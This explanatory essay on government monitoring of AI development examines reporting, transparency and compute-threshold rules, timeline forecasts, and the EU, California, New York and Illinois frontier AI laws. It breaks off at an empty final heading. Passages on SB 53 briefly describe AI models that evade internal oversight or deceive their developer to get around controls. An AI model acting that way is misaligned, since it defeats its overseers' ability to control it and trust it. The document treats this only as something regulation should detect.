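# Government monitoring of AI development as groundwork for later regulation

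## What does it mean for a government to monitor AI development?

Government monitoring of AI development is the repeated collection of information about what AI systems can do, how much computing power goes into them, who builds and uses them, and what goes wrong with them. Governments routinely collect such information in other fields. Statistical offices track prices, and central banks use the inflation figures to set interest rates. Health ministries ran COVID-19 dashboards. Many researchers and officials want similar monitoring of AI in place before detailed regulation arrives. They reason that a government that knew more about how companies develop and use AI could write better rules faster.

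### The basic terms

Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing text to producing computer code, and other companies build products on it. A developer trains the model by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal settings until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

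Governments care about training compute because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Developers also have to budget for compute before training begins, so the figure exists before anyone can test the finished model. Lawmakers have therefore set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply, at figures such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute is a crude measure of danger. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it a promising proxy for high-risk capabilities but warned that more efficient training or more specialised models could make it less useful.

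An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it deceives its user. Evaluations measure what governments worry about more directly than compute does, but they require skilled people and a model to test, and they cover only what testers thought to check.

Registration requires a developer to identify itself to an agency as a company that a law covers. It may give the agency little more than a name and a contact, but without it the agency has to work out for itself which companies the law covers.

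A transparency requirement makes a company publish information, while a reporting requirement makes it give information to a government agency, often in confidence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two legal scholars who want governments to prepare to regulate AI before they commit to particular rules, explains what each is good for. Publication lets academics, campaigners and rival firms check the information, which adds many more readers than any agency employs, but companies would harm themselves by publishing trade secrets. Confidential reports can go into more detail, but outsiders cannot check them, and the agency must be able to understand them and keep them secure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly a transparency law and requires developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry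 and Security proposed a reporting rule, later abandoned, that would have required companies to send it the results of internal safety tests.

### What a government can monitor

AI models' capabilities are the most obvious thing for a government to monitor. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models before release, and Winter and Bullock note that it shares the results with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

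Governments already hold records that can help them track computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that British officials combine financial reports, import duties and export-control data with information companies volunteer to estimate the country's current compute use and near-term demand.

Information about developers includes who they are and how they manage risk. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company writes a "safety and security framework" describing its precautions and in some cases sends it to the European AI Office.

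The best-known collection of AI incidents in 2023 was the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit. It gathers news reports of AI systems failing or causing harm, so it covers spectacular public failures more than common, low-level ones. A government database could add cases that regulators know about but the press does not.

The use of AI in the economy is the least secret of these subjects, and monitoring it is the most like gathering ordinary statistics. AI Watch, a project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, publishes dashboards on investment and on the AI industry in each member state, along with an annual index.

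### Early ignorance, late control

Technology tends to change faster than law. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, and Winter and Bullock consider AI an especially hard case because developers may not notice all of a model's abilities at first. Passing laws faster would solve only part of the problem, because legislators would still need to know what to legislate about.

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. He wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", because in its early stages, when control is feasible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (reproduced in full in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control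 of Educational Computer Technology*). Later writers tend to shorten the passage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, omit "and not rarely impossible", which weakens the claim. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes a shorter sentence from Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or the dependence of whole societies on driving. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then so much else depended on the car that change was expensive.

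Monitoring is an attempt to ease the first half of this dilemma by learning about harms while the technology is still easy to change. Croy pointed out that monitoring itself requires some ability to predict. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have known to monitor the air or guessed what monitoring it would cost. His answer was that knowledge comes in degrees, and that for most technologies it falls somewhere between total ignorance and perfect hindsight. AI looks more predictable in this respect than the car did in 1908. The systems that troubled governments around 2020 had spent well over a decade in research, and researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Those laws give a rough forecast of how capable the next model will be, but they don't predict what people will do with it, which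 is the part Collingridge thought unknowable.

Genus and Stirling complain that later writers reduce Collingridge's advice to monitoring and a continual search for error, when he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open so as not to depend on any one. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he was never very specific about when "early" ends and "late" begins. People who agree on the dilemma still disagree about how much of the early period remains for AI.

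### The 2021 proposal

Later British work built on a plan by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), starts with technologies that took governments by surprise. Companies had widely deployed facial recognition, tools for faking video and opaque recommendation systems before governments had any means of examining them. Officials mostly learned about AI by calling in experts when something came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and too slow.

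Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is measurement repeated over time so that changes become visible. In 2018, a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial facial recognition systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft, and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems for similar flaws. Each study tested systems at a single point in time. Companies keep updating these systems with new data, so a product that passes one year may fail the next, and only continued testing would reveal the change. Monitoring several kinds of AI would also let governments compare their progress. If AI tools for attacking computer networks were improving much faster than tools for defending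 them, for example, a government could shift research money towards defence.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track two broad areas. The first was the behaviour of systems already in use: their biases, their reliability in unfamiliar conditions, and their potential for misuse. Where good tests did not exist, they thought the state should pay for them, for instance by assembling recordings of regional accents to check whether speech recognition works for everyone. The second was research in progress, for which much of the data was free. Officials could count AI papers (computer vision accounted for 31.7% of those posted to the main preprint server in 2020). They could follow scores on standard tests such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and compare them with scores on harder versions to see whether reliability was keeping pace with accuracy. They could also note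 when training datasets grew from millions of images to billions, and read in published papers how much compute each result had taken. Language models in particular were a reason to track compute, because knowing who was using large amounts would show early which companies were about to have powerful systems.

"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" argues for doing this work inside government, though contractors and universities could do part of it. Officials who set the questions would get answers that fit the decisions they face. The work would also train public servants to analyse advanced technology, and they would then advise other departments and improve the state's technical relations with industry and academia. A government that owned its datasets and search tools could use them for new purposes without depending on a supplier. The paper also warns that a state could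 set up a measurement body that is poorly connected to policymakers and produces information they don't need.

For that reason they proposed to start small, with eight pilot projects, each tied to a policy need. To deal with bias, officials would survey existing datasets, find out whom they leave out, and fund new ones to fill the gaps. They would analyze publications to see where a country's research was strong or falling behind. Competitions would gauge progress in areas such as industrial robots or the security of computer vision, and grants would improve testing methods in commercially important fields. Other pilots would track the use of AI for particular work tasks, to anticipate effects on jobs, and its adoption in each sector. One would record cases of harm across the country. Another would track who controls the main inputs to AI (skilled people, computing power and data). This pilot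 bears most directly on later regulation, because its stated purpose was to learn which companies policymakers would need to regulate.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that over the following years, if governments did none of this, private companies would take advantage of the missing infrastructure to deploy AI that harmed others, and governments would have no tools to respond. They expected the knowledge gap between government and industry to widen until a deployment surprised policymakers, who would then make hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws. Other interests would fill the information gap, most likely through industry-funded measurement schemes that served commercial ends.

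None of these predictions has a date or a clear measure, so judging whether they came true is partly subjective. The one about harmful deployment is so broad that almost any bad product would confirm it. The prediction of a widening gap has firmer support. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training compute, hardware or data, citing competition and safety. It is less clear whether hurried lawmaking followed. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) described policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT as hasty and panicked, but Whittlestone had made the original prediction, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

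The forecast that commercial interests would capture AI monitoring was rather inaccurate, at least at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed seven existing monitoring efforts in 2023. Two came from the same pair of venture capitalists, and the rest belonged to a university, two non-profits, a forecasting company with a public-benefit charter, and the European Commission. The institute worried more about the private efforts' fragility than their bias, because several relied on volunteers, news coverage, or whatever developers chose to reveal.

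### From public data to inside information

In a footnote to their 2021 plan, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should study what is commercially available and should not seek more from a company than an ordinary customer could expect to get. They allowed that monitoring for security might involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats. Otherwise the plan relied on developers continuing to publish details of their systems, which they could quickly stop doing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

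Within two years Whittlestone had changed her approach. In June 2023 she and Nikhil Mulani proposed, in a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that companies send the British government confidential "training run reports". Each report would give the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, their location and provider, and the results of every evaluation of the model, including tests for dangerous abilities such as weapon design. Developers would ideally file a first version at least a month before training and another at least a month before release, then update it afterwards. The scheme would be voluntary, cover only the largest or most general models, and need a staff of three (a policy manager and two technical experts).

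Three leading developers had promised the government early access to their models that same week, but Mulani and Whittlestone did not think access could replace the reports. A finished model arrives too late for long-range planning, using it does not reveal some facts about it, and the government could not yet run all the tests that companies ran. They also warned that reports might leak to competitors or criminals, and that a company that has to hand over bad test results might stop looking for them. The government might therefore have to promise limits on how it would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability.

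A month later the Ada Lovelace Institute went further, proposing three immediate pilots: a national record of AI harms and failures, regular data on compute use, and a request that developers tell the government before they begin large training runs. It argued that if companies did not volunteer the information the government needed, the law could require them to disclose it for systems above some threshold of risk. Britain's options were limited, however, because many of the most advanced models came from companies abroad and its legal powers mostly stopped at the border. In two years the proposals had moved from reading published papers to the possibility of compulsory disclosure. Supporters mainly have this newer kind of monitoring in mind when they say that gathering information now will allow governments to regulate faster later.

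Proponents expect monitoring to shorten the time between a decision to regulate and the enforcement of rules by a staffed agency. A law that lets an agency collect information gives it legal powers that the government can later extend. Officials learn from the reports and registrations which developers and data centres a new rule would cover. Handling these documents trains staff to judge technical claims and run evaluations before enforcement depends on those skills. Through regular contact, officials also learn whom to call at each company when a rule is needed quickly, and companies learn how officials treat their confidential information.

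## Why measure first when nobody knows how soon powerful AI will come?

A government that pays for registers, reports and trained staff may never need them, or may need them before they are ready. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue in detail for paying anyway. In their April 2026 essay, they advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate AI well later. They call this strategy radical optionality. It keeps many choices open, and it is radical because they think hardly any amount of money or political effort would be too much.

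### The premises

The case depends on four assumptions. The most disputed is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. Winter and Bullock don't defend this assumption, since others have debated it at length. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extended the period to "15 years or so" and wrote that even a small chance is enough for the argument. A reader can therefore think transformative AI unlikely and still accept the rest. The only people Bullock doesn't try to persuade are those who are certain that it won't come in their lifetimes.

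They also assume deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will follow, and how society should respond. One reason is that AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, so progress may compound and suddenly speed up. Another is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. These underestimates are a good reason to prepare for unexpectedly fast progress, but they don't show that AI will keep improving at its present rate.

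The third assumption is that a transformative technology with both military and civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone wants private buyers to acquire freely, and think AI's military uses might be as significant as those of nuclear fission. The assumption depends heavily on that comparison, since someone who expects AI to matter the way electricity did could call it transformative without thinking of it as a weapon. Courts and existing agencies already provide some oversight, so this assumption alone doesn't show that a government needs new institutions.

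The argument is urgent because of its last assumption, that institutions take years to build. If they could be built quickly, a government could wait for better evidence. But it has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information, and write legal powers that are flexible but still lawful. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Winter and Bullock point to the trouble the American and European governments have had hiring AI specialists, but they don't estimate how many years it takes to build these institutions.

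Winter and Bullock think the same preparation would be useful in very different futures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will take over the development of the most powerful AI in an emergency project like the Manhattan Project, starting perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid such centralisation by developing technologies that favour defenders over attackers. Winter and Bullock side with neither. Aschenbrenner's project would go better if officials already had good information and qualified people, and the future Buterin wants is more likely if governments have some alternative to an emergency takeover.

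### Spending that will probably be wasted

Economists and planners call a measure "low-regret" when it is worth taking under most forecasts and costs little if it proves unnecessary. Winter and Bullock make an extreme version of the case for such measures. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance that the money spent on some preparation would be wasted, the remaining 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

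With a 5% chance of success, a programme breaks even on average if its benefit when it succeeds is 20 times its cost. A thousandfold return requires a benefit of 20,000 times the cost. A programme costing $100 million (an invented figure) would therefore need to produce a benefit of $2 billion to break even and $2 trillion to meet their claim. Two trillion dollars is not absurd if the stakes are as large as the Industrial Revolution, but the programme itself has to cause that much improvement, and they speak only of "some positive impact", which could be small.

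The calculation also assumes that a failed programme would waste money but do no other harm. If a programme had a 5% chance of doing good and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit would be zero, and the money would still be spent. Monitoring could do harm if officials misused their powers or if politicians used it as an excuse to delay rules. Winter and Bullock accept that officials might abuse new powers, and they rely on supervision by elected bodies and on measures that leave little room for abuse.

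For this reason they keep the argument to measures that barely burden developers, such as reporting requirements. They estimate that the Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The estimate leaves out the work of compiling the reports, although the rule mostly covered results of tests the companies had run for themselves. They also think early reporting would benefit the companies, because if a government starts collecting information only in an emergency, inexperienced officials will be handling valuable trade secrets.

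This strategy stops making sense in two situations. If AI progress levels off and transformative systems are clearly not coming, most of the preparation is unnecessary. If such systems are imminent and serious dangers are already appearing, preparation is no longer enough, and a government may need substantive rules at once.

### An invented example

Lead time is the time a government needs to get from a decision to regulate to rules that a staffed agency enforces. In this invented example, an unprepared country has a lead time of 30 months (L0), and the same country with monitoring in place has a lead time of 12 months (L1). The warning (W) is the number of months between the decision to regulate and the harm that the rules are supposed to prevent. If the lead time is longer than the warning, the rules come too late. The months of delay that monitoring avoids are:

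max(0, L0 − W) − max(0, L1 − W)

Each "max(0, …)" keeps a government that finishes early from counting as less than zero months late. Three different warnings give these results:

| Warning (W) | Months late, unprepared | Months late, with monitoring | Months of delay avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 18 months | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 40 months of warning, even the unprepared country finishes in time, so monitoring makes no difference. With less than 12 months, monitoring shortens the delay by 18 months, the most it can, but the rules still come too late. If the warning is six months, for example, they arrive six months after the harm. Monitoring makes the difference between late and on time only when the warning is at least 12 months but less than 30. On very short timelines, a government that relied on monitoring alone would fail, and it would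 need some way to slow development or to act before its rules were complete.

Two of the example's assumptions could easily be wrong. Both countries get the same warning in the example, but regular reports might reveal a dangerous capability sooner. If they lengthened the prepared country's warning from 6 months to 12, its rules would arrive on time. But monitoring may shorten the lead time less than in the example, because legislators still have to negotiate and vote. If it cut the lead time only from 30 months to 24, the rules would still arrive 18 months late in the shortest case, six months earlier than without monitoring.

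### A fast forecast and a slow one

How much warning governments can expect depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, and forecasters disagree widely about that. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives some of the earliest dates. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as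 its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and the earlier ones comes from differing definitions, since a single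 company could have a superhuman researcher years before any product met the institute's standard.

Suppose a government decided in December 2026 to write rules that had to be in force by the time a superhuman researcher was forecast to arrive. One of the simpler models used by Lifland and colleagues puts that arrival in September 2027, nine months later. Using the invented lead times, the rules would be three months late if the government already had monitoring in place and 21 months late if it didn't, so monitoring would save 18 months. If the forecast date were 2039 or 2050, the rules would be ready years early either way, and monitoring would save nothing. An official who gave the fast forecast a 5% chance and the slow one 95% would expect monitoring to save 0.9 months (5% of 18). At even odds, the expected saving would be nine months. The official would then have to decide how much a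 month of earlier rules was worth.

This comparison understates the value of monitoring if the slow forecast is right. Governments are unlikely to write rules in 2026 for a danger they expect in 2050. They will wait for signs of it, and even with 24 years before powerful AI arrives, they could get only six months' warning of a particular danger. A distant date weakens the case for starting monitoring this year, because there would be time to start later, but officials would still need the information when the danger came close. If the fast forecast is right, the comparison overstates the value of monitoring. The 12-month lead time applies to a government that already monitors AI companies, and one that began in December 2026 could hardly have a trained staff and a settled reporting system by the following September. If Lifland and colleagues are right, most of the benefit goes to governments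 that started earlier.

The forecasters who expect slower progress also give some support to the premise that transformative AI may come soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance to the level that includes agriculture and 11% to the level above it, which includes the rise of humans. Together, these make a 35% chance of something like what Winter and Bullock call transformative AI within about 14 years, which is longer than their ten-year timeframe but within Bullock's fifteen.

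Neither forecast has been stable or accurate enough to plan around. FutureSearch recorded that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the AI Futures forecasters, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had hardly changed and that real progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The 2027 forecast came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the group now believed it had.

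The slow forecasters have underestimated recent progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months of results are weak evidence about 2050, but they are a reason not to treat the slow dates as the cautious choice.

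Choosing the right expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable.

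In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly less than 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Monitoring meets only the second requirement, since it is useful if powerful AI takes longer, but Zvi had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues respond to their own forecast by calling not for more monitoring but for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement.

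### Leaving it to the market

Some people would rather governments did not prepare at all. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the state would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through tools such as voluntary standards. They concede that governments have often done more harm than good when regulating new technologies. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented.

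Their main reply is that people who want to leave AI to the market tacitly assume it won't become very powerful. Few libertarians would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, whatever they think of nuclear power stations. This argument is persuasive only if AI turns out to resemble a weapon. Their better reply is that an unprepared government may still intervene. Once politicians realise society is about to change, they may pass harsh, clumsy rules that hurt companies without protecting anyone. Bullock adds that if public demand for regulation surges, companies may prefer a government that can regulate in a competent, targeted way. Someone who doubts that demand will surge has less reason to accept this.

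Others want private bodies to do most of the regulating. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed one such scheme. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped write the 2021 monitoring plan, have proposed another, in which private regulators compete for customers. Winter and Bullock like much of this, but point out that both schemes need a skilled public office to license the private regulators and withdraw licences from bad ones. Private bodies also lack the legal power to make a company obey. If developers agreed on a safety standard and one broke it to get ahead, the others couldn't force it to comply.

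### Strict rules now

Other critics think monitoring is far too little. Some want a ban on certain research, or a licensing system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, under which developers would have to show that a system is safe before building it. They often appeal to the precautionary principle. The most extreme form of this principle forbids any activity that might endanger the public until those who want to carry it out prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation itself can do. They mostly accept the European Union's milder version, which weighs that harm against the harm of failing to regulate.

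Supporters of measuring first have more trouble answering the argument from extinction. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs a large and likely benefit. They answer that restrictions in democracies would leave authoritarian states free to continue, and that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as unlimited as its risks. Their own case for spending on monitoring also multiplies a small chance by enormous stakes. They would say that monitoring risks only money, whereas a ban gives up benefits that might save lives.

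Winter and Bullock are also sceptical of anticipatory governance, in which regulators try to predict how a technology will develop and write rules in advance. Rules are hard to change once people have organised their affairs around them, so a wrong guess can last for years. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has worked out better. Two examples can't show how often early regulation fails, and Winter and Bullock admit that their own strategy depends on some predictions.

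Finally, they urge supporters of strict rules to back monitoring as well, because monitoring laws can pass. They judged that a treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future, whereas California and New York have enacted transparency laws. Barnett and Scher (2025) had already raised concerns about light regulation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect that without a change of course, AI will probably cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They think light regulation can't last because governments will step in as AI becomes strategically important, and that in the meantime companies may release models that help people make biological weapons.

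Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development whenever they decide to. They also want governments to then use it to halt frontier development until researchers can justify continuing. People who don't expect a catastrophe could still want the switch, since it could also help governments counter terrorism and other threats to national security.

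### Losing the power to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could make such a halt impossible. The halt would be an international agreement to forbid training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade. The agreement concentrates on training because training is much easier to control than use. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can then run it on only a few chips.

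Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take this option away from governments. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse. Three of these are training a dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can operate by itself. Nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone, and the full weights (the internal settings that make up a trained model) of the leading openly available models take up only about one terabyte.

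The other two are new, more efficient kinds of AI and steady progress in algorithms, which reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. At the fast rate it would take about 3 × 10^22, far below the thresholds in current laws. If a government waited, dangerous training could stop needing large data centres before the government had a working register of them.

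Much of Barnett's advice resembles that of Winter and Bullock. He wants governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and to protect whistleblowers. He also suggests placing permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. But he wants this information mainly so that governments can restrain AI development, and his proposals are more demanding as a result. Chips would have to confirm their location in order to function, and states would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres. Barnett calls the costs of his proposals relatively small, though a small firm that wanted its own chips might disagree. Under these rules, it would be hard to keep Winter and Bullock's promise of a negligible burden on innovation.

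They also differ on when a government should act. Winter and Bullock want the government to be ready in case it "becomes clear that regulation is needed". Barnett doubts that this will become clear in time. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell in advance that a new model will be able to automate AI research, and existing tests often miss important abilities. He therefore recommends acting before the evidence is conclusive. His doubts apply to his own proposals too, because even with every report he asks for, a government would find it hard to decide which test result should lead it to stop a company.

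## What must AI developers tell governments, and have those duties grown?

Governments have so far asked developers for much less than Barnett wants. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents and describe how they manage risk. The European and Californian duties already apply, while New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's start on 1 January 2027.

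| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Responsible body | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general |
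| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Documents about risk | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Framework and transparency reports, published; summaries of risk from internal use, sent in confidence | Written safety plans and risk assessments | Published framework and transparency reports |
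| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions (Code of Practice) | None required | None required | Independent audit every year |

### Reports to Brussels

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the European market, must write technical documentation, give it to the AI Office on request, and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks that its model has crossed that threshold or will cross it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

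The Act doesn't say how many days companies have to report a serious incident, but the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

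Signatories also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model by the time they put that model on the European market. The model report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders see at most a summary. For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that ignored these duties. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

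### What California asks for

California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what it does about models that evade oversight inside the company. The law doesn't set a standard that these policies must meet, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

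When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives two kinds of confidential report. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a large developer's models, which the developer sends every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and the transparency report comes only with the release.

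Developers must also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but the law doesn't require them to send that notice to Cal OES as well. The 15-day report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

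Few events have to be reported. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category requires no actual harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses fall outside these categories, although a regulator trying to learn early would want reports of them.

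### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes this deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, that will register developers, charge them fees and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

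Illinois went further on verification when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check each year whether a company complies with the law, which also sets rules on what they may see and must publish. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections and a requirement to disclose information to the state start in January 2027, and the requirements for audits and safety frameworks start a year later. Airia (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours.

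The audit requirement fills a gap that critics had found in SB 53. A company in California must keep the promises in its framework, but no official or auditor routinely checks that it does. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

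### What officials have received

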